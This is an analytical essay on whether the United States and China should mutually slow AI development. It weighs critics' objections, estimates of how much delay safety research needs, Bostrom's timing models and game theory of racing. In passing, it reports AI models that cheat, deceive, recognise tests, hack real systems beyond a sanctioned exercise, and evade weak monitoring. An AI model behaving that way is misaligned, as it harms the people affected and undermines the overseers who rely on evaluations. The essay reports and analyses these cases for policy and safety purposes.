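Anyone who is confident that others won't stop can promise to stop if everyone else does, get credit for caution, and go on racing. The research group AI Impacts asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk, don't arrange a pause among themselves. It concedes that they would also need China's leader, but implies that at least one of them could contact him.

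The difficulty is greater than this suggests, because competition law may prevent American companies from agreeing to limit what they develop, and no chief executive can order inspections in China. The question is still fair, because these four men have far more power than most people to make their own condition come true. A low estimate of the chances doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere, but it makes his efforts to improve them a better guide to his sincerity than the pledge itself.

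Amodei's record on that test is mixed. Anthropic let in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, delayed a training run, and planned to bring together officials, scientists and competitors to discuss how a pause might work. Amodei has also supported the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach an agreement on AI safety. But Amodei wants export controls that China resents, and he hasn't said what proof of a Chinese halt he would accept.

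A pledge is also more likely to be an excuse if it is all or nothing. Under Hassabis's condition, one reckless company could release all the others from any duty to pause. He could instead offer to slow down a little if the other leading American companies did, and much more if the Chinese ones joined them. Amodei's three steps have roughly this structure, but without amounts or dates. If he named an amount for each step, his competitors and the Chinese government could test whether he meant it by doing their part.

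## The view that mutual restraint is naive or self-defeating

The Trump administration, many technology investors and a number of national-security writers disagree with the premise of the proposals so far, that a bargain between Washington and Beijing is worth seeking. Some consider restraint naive because they expect that the rivals will never make a deal or that one of them will break it. Others consider it self-defeating because they think that even a deal both sides kept would leave them worse off. Better inspections might answer the first objection, but they can't answer the second.

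Critics also disagree about whether AI poses a real danger of catastrophe. If it doesn't, restraint has drawbacks and no benefits. Critics who accept that the danger is real but still expect restraint to make matters worse are harder to answer.

### The Trump administration's reasons

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

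The goal of winning predates this dispute. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes the race as "America's to win" and calls for global dominance in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has given a reason for it that doesn't depend on believing in a hoax. In June 2026 he named China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts the need for some guardrails, but he has said that America would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves.

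The administration therefore thinks AI is powerful enough to decide which country leads the world, but not especially hard to control. These beliefs are compatible, since nuclear weapons are also enormously powerful and don't act on their own. But the argument depends heavily on the belief about control. Bessent's warning gives a good reason to fear a Chinese victory, but it doesn't show that an American victory would be safe. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, neither country would gain anything by winning the race.

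David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs a White House advisory council, questions the companies' motives. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes his charge that Amodei's plan smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. Sacks also thinks the companies fear lawsuits if their products cause a damaging cyberattack. Trump, by contrast, asked why any industry would request rules that would bankrupt it. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because rules that entrench the leading companies are unlikely to ruin them as well.

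Sacks adds that a company frightened by its own models can stop developing them without anyone's permission. This is a fair challenge to executives who warn of disaster and carry on. But it fits badly with the administration's main argument, that slowing down would let China take the lead. By that argument, it shouldn't matter whether American companies slowed down by law or by choice, yet Sacks says he would support a company that chose to.

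Others suspect the campaigners more than the companies. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of using polls to find whatever message will turn people against AI. The writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. Such suspicions may be justified in particular cases, but they don't help in judging how large the danger is.

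### Will anyone make the deal?

The simplest charge of naivety is that the two governments don't want a deal, and there was plenty of evidence for it in the autumn of 2026. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then told the Security Council that there was no case for pausing the technology and that countries should make their own arrangements for it (Anadolu, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

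Xi did not seem to share this view. He said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted Trump's position even with Xi's.

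But Xi's remark is limited evidence that China would accept restraint. Ten days earlier, his foreign ministry had objected to the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). A government can favour human control and UN oversight while rejecting any limit on its own progress. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao 2026) reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option.

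The two governments have agreed on smaller steps that do not limit either country's AI development. Besides the incident hotline, by November they had planned a dialogue to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps show that both governments see some shared danger, even though Trump calls the worst version of it a hoax.

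The critics are right that no deal to slow AI development is close. But American officials have less reason to attribute this to China, because their own government has refused to propose a deal. A prediction by either government that a deal is impossible is also partly self-fulfilling, since both would have to sign it.

### An open society and a closed one

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, responded to the Statement on Superintelligence by pointing out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. AEI argued that a moratorium in America alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies" and help China (quoted in Roussel et al.).

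Most supporters of mutual restraint would accept AEI's objection to a halt in America alone. To extend it to a mutual halt, AEI must also argue that China would cheat. Its earlier article *Stop the AI Pause* cites a precedent for such cheating, the Soviet Union's secret breach of the treaty banning biological weapons.

Critics who cite the precedent reason that treaties bind open societies more tightly than closed ones. If an American company broke an agreement, an employee might tell a journalist, a competitor might sue, or Congress might hold hearings. A Chinese laboratory working under state secrecy would face far less of this pressure, so an agreement signed by both countries could in practice bind only the United States.

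The biological weapons case is serious. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992.

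However, the treaty had no inspection system, and germ laboratories are small and look much like vaccine laboratories, whereas a frontier training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. The comparison is therefore a weak argument against limits on large training runs, but a much stronger one against bans on research, which small teams can do with few chips. It supports MIRI's critics more than it supports critics of Plan A, which would keep most chips in inspected sites.

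Inspections may even favour the United States, as the more open society. Chinese analysts can already learn a good deal about American AI from court cases, company filings and the press, whereas American analysts know less about Chinese laboratories. If both countries admitted inspectors, the United States would probably gain more new information. That gives Beijing a reason to resist, so the difference between the two systems may be a better argument that China will refuse inspections than that it will evade them.

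The case against restraint does not depend on doubting that AI is dangerous. If anything, it gets stronger as the stakes rise, because secret germ weapons gave the Soviet Union little usable advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, while breaking out of an AI agreement might give a country a decisive one.

### Giving away the lead

Many security writers see America's lead as the only thing that could make China accept limits. The terms a country will accept depend on what it expects to happen if the talks fail. China has a reason to settle if it expects to lose an open race, but it can keep talking and wait if it expects to catch up while America slows down.

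Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He considered an early safety treaty fanciful. He argued that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it would also see that being months behind could mean permanent defeat. Greater fear of AI would therefore increase both the desire for a deal and the temptation to race. He wanted the democracies to build a commanding lead and then, once it was clear that China could not win, offer it a share of the benefits.

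The first half of this argument is a good reply to people who think a sufficiently frightening incident would produce a treaty, because an incident that demonstrates the danger of AI usually demonstrates its power too. Amodei takes a similar view of bargaining. Stan reported that his September essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

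The timing is the weak part of Aschenbrenner's plan. America would be sure of winning only when it had, or nearly had, the systems that restraint is meant to delay, so it would have taken most of the risk by the time it offered China generous terms. China might also see the commanding lead coming and respond with sabotage or a crash programme instead of waiting for the offer.

A lead in AI is useful in negotiations only if the country that holds it is willing to trade part of it at some point. If the gap between American and Chinese models keeps narrowing, the United States will have less to offer later, and a government that refuses to bargain until its position improves may find that its position has weakened.

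Whether restraint gives away the lead depends on the terms. If both countries cut their research by the same proportion on the same day, the leader stays ahead. It gives up its lead if it stops first for a long time, or if it accepts a ceiling and lets the follower catch up to it. The objection therefore applies strongly to Lifland's open-ended American pause and to Plan A, but only weakly to equal and simultaneous cuts. China may refuse equal cuts because they would keep it behind.

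Some people who want America to win the AI race also want it to prepare for a deal. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Beall (2025) called for American dominance through "deregulation and acceleration", but also urged the country to prepare for superintelligence. He recalled how the superpowers stepped back from nuclear annihilation in the Cuban missile crisis.

### Third countries and open models

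Critics argue that even if the United States and China both kept their promises, companies elsewhere would take customers from American and Chinese firms and eventually pass them. The Wilson Center's essay *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race*, by a former member of Congress, warns that China "will happily add any customer the US excludes" and that lost sales mean less money for research. That warning concerns export restrictions, but the same could happen if American companies held back. VOA reported that Trump's strategy for dominance is to get the whole world running on American technology. That would be difficult if American products had stopped improving.

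The Wilson Center's warning applies mainly to a one-sided American slowdown, because in a mutual one China would slow down too. The remaining competitors, such as France or the Gulf states, are well behind. If the United States and China stopped at today's frontier, a third country could not offer anything better until it had caught up. Scher and colleagues guessed that catching up would take a couple of years, and the few companies that make AI chips could delay it further by refusing to supply that country.

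Open-weight models shorten the time other countries need to catch up. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep it, even if the developer's government later signs an agreement, and can train it further without repeating the expensive early stages. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An agreement that limited training but allowed the release of any model below the limit would give every other country an advanced starting point. Bessent expected his September talks with China to cover both open and closed models, so American officials were at least aware of the problem.

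This argument implies that restraint between two countries can work only for a limited time. The United States and China could slow down for some months without anyone else's consent, but a decade-long slowdown would need the cooperation of most countries that can buy chips. People who doubt the danger will conclude that restraint is futile, as Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) did. Those who accept the danger can instead see a reason to bring more countries in, since an unsupervised project in a third country would threaten everyone.

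### What delay would cost

Technologists who oppose restraint often care less about China than about the benefits of AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a more measured case. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, Castro replied in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

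A rough calculation shows how much restraint would have to lower the risk of catastrophe to justify a delay. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is very optimistic, and restraint postponed it by one year. The delay would then lead to 30 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, it would be justified if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%.

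If the risk is around 10%, a year's delay would be justified even if it reduced that risk only slightly. If the total risk is 0.1%, no delay could be justified on this measure. The calculation leaves out higher living standards, which favour speed, and future generations, which favour caution. It also assumes that people would use the year well. If they didn't, or if companies spent it storing up progress to release all at once, the delay would cause deaths without preventing any.

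Many who object that restraint would forgo benefits also doubt the risk. In ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), Castro wrote that proposals to ban superintelligence rest on "speculation, not evidence", and he preferred audits of high-risk systems and incident monitoring. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objected that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit when no country had stationed any there, and a ban is much easier to agree on before anyone has something to give up.

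Castro also warns that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. This is true of a nation that acts alone, but under a mutual limit the two main rivals would fall short only of what they might otherwise have achieved. That loss is real, but because the public could still use existing models, it is smaller than a comparison between advanced AI and no AI would suggest.

### The powers needed for enforcement

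Even people who fear AI have reason to take seriously AEI's complaint that a moratorium would empower bureaucracies. Agencies would have to inspect data centres, license chips and perhaps question researchers. They rarely give up such powers when the emergency ends, and an international agency would be further from voters than a national one. Trump went further and called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", according to the headline of Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

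In a related objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. If nobody could, the ban would either be permanent or end when an authorised body built the system to find out. That body would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

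Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, would accept less than proof. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he says the risk should be very low, though "not zero". Researchers could also learn a lot from weaker systems, and a ceiling that rises in steps is meant to let them do so. But MIRI insists that evidence from weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones, so Ball's question is harder for MIRI to answer than for supporters of a rising ceiling.

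Racing doesn't prevent governments from intervening either. The White House used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 because, as Garekar points out, no law dealt specifically with AI safety. A president who opposes new AI rules thus stretched an existing rule to stop a company from selling a product. A statute specifying when the government could intervene might leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

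The word "globalist" also fits some proposals better than others. A bilateral agreement, in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, needs no world authority, and either country could leave it. The inspections would still be intrusive, and the same inspectors could help an authoritarian government monitor its own scientists, which China's leaders would not see as a drawback.

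### A false sense of security

The last worry is that hopes of a deal could do damage even if no one signs it. Voters and legislators might relax, and Washington might loosen its controls on chips to keep the talks going. China resents those controls and would welcome looser ones.

The Wilson Center's author voted in 2001, as a new member of Congress, to continue normal trade relations with China because he expected trade and the internet to make it more open. He now considers that expectation mistaken. China instead used technology to strengthen its government and showed that a closed society could innovate. This is a good reason not to rely on an agreement to change what China wants, though he doesn't claim it proves that every agreement with China will fail. Arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense doesn't require such a change, since it assumes that the parties remain potential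 enemies.

Safeguards can also prevent complacency, as they did after the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the ban on condition that the government kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its ability to detect Soviet ones. But these safeguards also let the arms race continue, and the United States went on testing underground for almost thirty years after signing the treaty. An AI agreement with equally permissive safeguards might do little to slow AI development.

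Trump weakened export controls in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, although no agreement to restrain AI was in prospect. Commercial pressure seems at least as great a threat to the controls as hopes of a treaty. Still, anyone who wants both a deal and strict controls, as Amodei does, will have to decide whether the controls are negotiable. The United States should expect something verifiable in return if they are, and will need to offer something else that China wants if they are not.

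## Would the extra time make AI safer?

Restraint is worth its drawbacks only if people use the extra time well. Most supporters of a slowdown would spend it on alignment research, but their estimates of how long that research would take range from a year to several decades.

### A year or two, many years, or decades

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can provoke these failures and test remedies.

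This is a good reason to think safety research has become more productive, but next year's models will presumably be more informative still, so the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown again. Amodei answers that the danger is growing too. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's were last summer could take over the entire internet.

The AI Futures Project thinks many years are needed. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the research with AI. He calls those plans nebulous. Plan A would provide about ten years.

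MIRI's draft treaty would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, researchers still lack some of the basic knowledge needed even to estimate how much work remains.

Part of this disagreement is about how safe is safe enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety work halves it every year. After two years it is 5%, a large reduction by most standards, but getting it below 0.1% takes eight years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about the pace of research and still recommend very different delays.

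They also seem to disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks good to people who think its present approaches can solve the problem if it works carefully enough, but that things look grim for everyone to people who think the problem goes well beyond those approaches. Elsewhere he complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, since evidence that research has become easier doesn't show how much of it is left. But Lifland and MIRI haven't derived their longer estimates from a measured rate of progress either.

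### How far has safety work come?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. Anthropic previously rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their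 review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's reason matters more here than its verdict. If a model is safe because it is weak, it loses that safety as it improves, so a low rating this year is little evidence of safety next year. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

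In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although METR had much better access for this work, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

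The incidents of 2026 show more directly how models behave. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Ordinary users never encounter the model under these conditions.

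Anthropic also searched its own records for similar cases. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. So the company took about seven months to notice that one of its models had broken into a real system, but it can now search hundreds of millions of transcripts for such cases. Real failures to study and better tools for finding them are roughly what Amodei's argument predicts.

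Nobody has a good measure of the overall risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI nascent at best. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Without a way to measure the risk, researchers can't tell how fast it is falling, and the choice between two and twenty years of extra time depends on that rate.

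### Progress that piles up during a pause

A common objection is that a pause only stores up progress. If companies stop training new models but factories keep making chips and researchers keep inventing better methods, the first model trained after the pause could be much more capable than the last one trained before it.

Suppose AI is 24 months of normal progress away from a dangerous level, and companies stop training new models for 12 months. If all other progress stops too, AI reaches the dangerous level after 36 months. If half of the progress continues and companies can use it as soon as the pause ends, AI gets there after 30 months. If all of it continues, the first new model makes up the whole year and AI gets there after 24 months, the same as without a pause.

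In that last case the pause might make things worse. Researchers would have spent a year with old models instead of studying steadily stronger ones, and the public would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between. Anyone who accepts Amodei's argument that better models improve safety research should take this risk seriously.

The result changes if AI is only 3 months from the dangerous level. The same 12-month pause then gains 9 months, even if all the progress accumulates during the pause and arrives when it ends. But the first model after the pause would be 9 months of progress beyond the dangerous level, so the safety work has to be good enough for a much stronger system than the one people were worried about.

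Stored-up progress therefore cancels the delay only if nearly everything except training continues, the danger would not have arrived during the pause anyway, and companies can use all their stored progress at once. The first condition probably won't hold completely in a long pause, because researchers need large training runs to learn which of their new ideas work at full scale. It is much closer to being met in a short pause that covers only one kind of work. Lifland estimates that stored-up progress cancels over nine-tenths of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay.

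MIRI's proposed research bans would slow the build-up of ideas, though factories could keep making existing chips. Plan A would release stored progress gradually by raising its ceiling in steps. Both protections would end if the agreement suddenly collapsed, so the objection is strongest against a pause that its members are likely to abandon.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Delay could also mean more deaths, because a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what now kills people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of AI a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when launching a superintelligence would be best for the people already alive, and compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

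His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

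Few people would accept the first of these bargains. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. The model also counts only people now alive, as Bostrom stresses, so it treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

His more useful models calculate how long to wait while safety work lowers the risk. If the rist starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, and at 50% it is 2.6 years. At 99% it drops to under ten months, because the work is finished so quickly. Some results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is again to launch immediately,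 but if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months, ending when the rate drops to 5%. He advises developers to build such a system quickly and then be ready to slow down.

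These rates are assumptions, and the plan needs developers to stop when they are most tempted to continue. MIRI would add that such a system might be too dangerous to keep and study. Häggström calls the paper a case for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. The label fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second. Bostrom also suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems approached, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres stood idle. This would be mutual restraint, but it would start much later and last much less time than most supporters of restraint want.

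### What a delay is worth

A simplified version of Bostrom's calculation shows what the three answers depend on. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that otherwise everyone then alive would benefit. Each year of delay lowers the remaining risk by some fraction, but some people die while waiting. The table gives the share of people alive today who would live to benefit. The 2-year delay represents Amodei's answer, the 10-year delay the AI Futures Project's, and the 30-year delay MIRI's.

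| Yearly fall in risk | Yearly deaths while waiting | No delay | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% | 80% | 79% | 76% | 68% |
| 10% | 0.75% | 80% | 83% | 86% | 79% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 80% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 80% | 76% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 80% | 80% | 72% | 46% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 80% | 90% | 78% | 47% |

For example, if the risk falls by 10% a year, it is about 7% after ten years, which leaves a 93% chance of a good outcome. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, about 93% of today's population would still be alive then. Someone alive today would therefore have about an 86% chance (93% of 93%) of living to see a good outcome.

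The lower death rate is close to the real one, and the higher one is Bostrom's. He assumes a constant rate that gives people 40 more years to live on average. This overstates deaths in the near future more than threefold, which makes short delays look worse than they are. The lower rate understates deaths over the 30-year delay, because today's population would age. A rate like Bostrom's could still be right if people were exposed to other disasters during the delay, such as engineered pandemics.

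At the real death rate, the best of these delays is two years if safety work each year halves the risk, and ten years if it cuts the risk by a tenth. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, every delay does harm. Thirty years is never the best choice in the table, but it would be if the starting risk were much higher. With a risk of 95% that falls by a tenth each year, 5% of people would benefit from an immediate launch, 23% from a launch after two years, 62% after ten and 77% after thirty. MIRI's case for a long halt therefore depends on its near-certainty of disaster at least as much as on its doubts about the pace of research. Counting future generations would also favour longer delays, provided the risk kept falling.

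### What would settle the dispute?

The most useful evidence would show whether safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could fix a failure in one model, predict publicly whether the fix will work in a stronger one, and check. Several correct predictions in a row would support Amodei. If the same failures kept returning in new forms, the AI Futures Project's longer estimate would seem more plausible.

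Researchers could also hide bad goals in models and see whether a separate team finds them, including in models that recognise when someone is testing them. If the team regularly found the hidden goals, that would answer much of METR's criticism. Lifland's doubts about automated safety research would weaken if AI systems produced alignment results that human experts checked and found sound.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is a small test of whether progress gets stored up during a pause. If its next model is about as capable as the earlier trend implies for its release date, the delay will have achieved very little. One late model is weak evidence, but longer pauses would be better tests.

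Outsiders can learn from such results only if companies publish them, which is Cotra's main demand. Published results might still not persuade MIRI, which doubts that evidence from weaker systems carries over to much stronger ones. To change its mind, researchers would probably have to show that their methods work and explain why.

Measuring how fast the risk is falling may matter more than agreeing on how large it is now. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay is 2.6 years for someone who starts from a 20% risk and 4.9 years for someone who starts from 99%. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best delays are eight months and almost sixteen years, respectively.

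## Is racing each side's best move?

Even if a delay would make everyone safer, a government might do better by racing. Many opponents of restraint assume this. They reason that if China stops, America gains by continuing, and if China doesn't stop, America can't risk stopping either. That describes a prisoner's dilemma, but whether the AI race is one depends on what each government expects to gain by winning.

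### How one belief changes the game

Suppose countries A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. For each country, the present situation is worth 0, winning the race is worth 10, and losing it is worth −20. A country that races alone is sure to win. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is −5. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

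| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| A races | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −5 by racing and −20 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sides racing is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Yet each country gets −5 when both race, and would get 0 if both held back.

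Now suppose both governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it, a disaster worth −100 to both countries. Nothing else changes. Racing alone is now worth −12, because an 80% chance of 10 adds 8 points and a 20% chance of −100 subtracts 20.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −36, −12 |
| A races | −12, −36 | −24, −24 |

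A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. The game has become a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the one in which they hold back.

The switch comes when the risk of losing control passes one in eleven, because racing alone is then worse than the present situation. That threshold depends on how bad a disaster is compared with how good victory is, and it would rise to one in three if leaders thought a disaster no worse than losing the race. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual halt isn't losing. Bessent's fear that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead therefore doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma, although it does make trusting China riskier.

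### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main assumption behind racing also gives each side a reason not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. But a system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its developer lost control of it. Its abilities would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

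The same assumption gives a rival reason to attack first. China could see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent and strike the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then America would have no need to race it. America might keep the project secret, but its energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. They add that even an American victory could end American democracy, since the few people in control of the system could overpower everyone else.

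Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a stag hunt. In their hypothetical payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. They concede that a state could understand the danger of superintelligence and still build it. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America thinks China building one would be as bad as human extinction, it will build its own, because 10% is less than 20%. Even an imperfect agreement would make holding back the better choice if it cut the chance of China building one to 5%.

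This argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage from AI. Someone who wants America to lead for commercial reasons has not assumed that AI could defeat armies, but also has much less to fear from coming second.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes similar stakes but reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a country doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely by waiting, so it has no reason to wait, however severe the catastrophe would be. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country survives by waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

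The right-hand column of the second table works like this model. Once B is racing, A faces the 20% risk whatever it does, so the risk lowers the value of both A's options by 20 points and can't affect its choice. In the left-hand column, where B holds back, A can remove the risk by holding back too. The bleak conclusion is therefore correct for a country whose rival will race regardless, but it doesn't show that the rival will do so.

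### How rivalry and information erode safety

Countries that race also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that decision. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

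The table applies their formulas to a case in which a team's ability ranges from 0 to 2. A team that drops all precautions gains one point, half of that range.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

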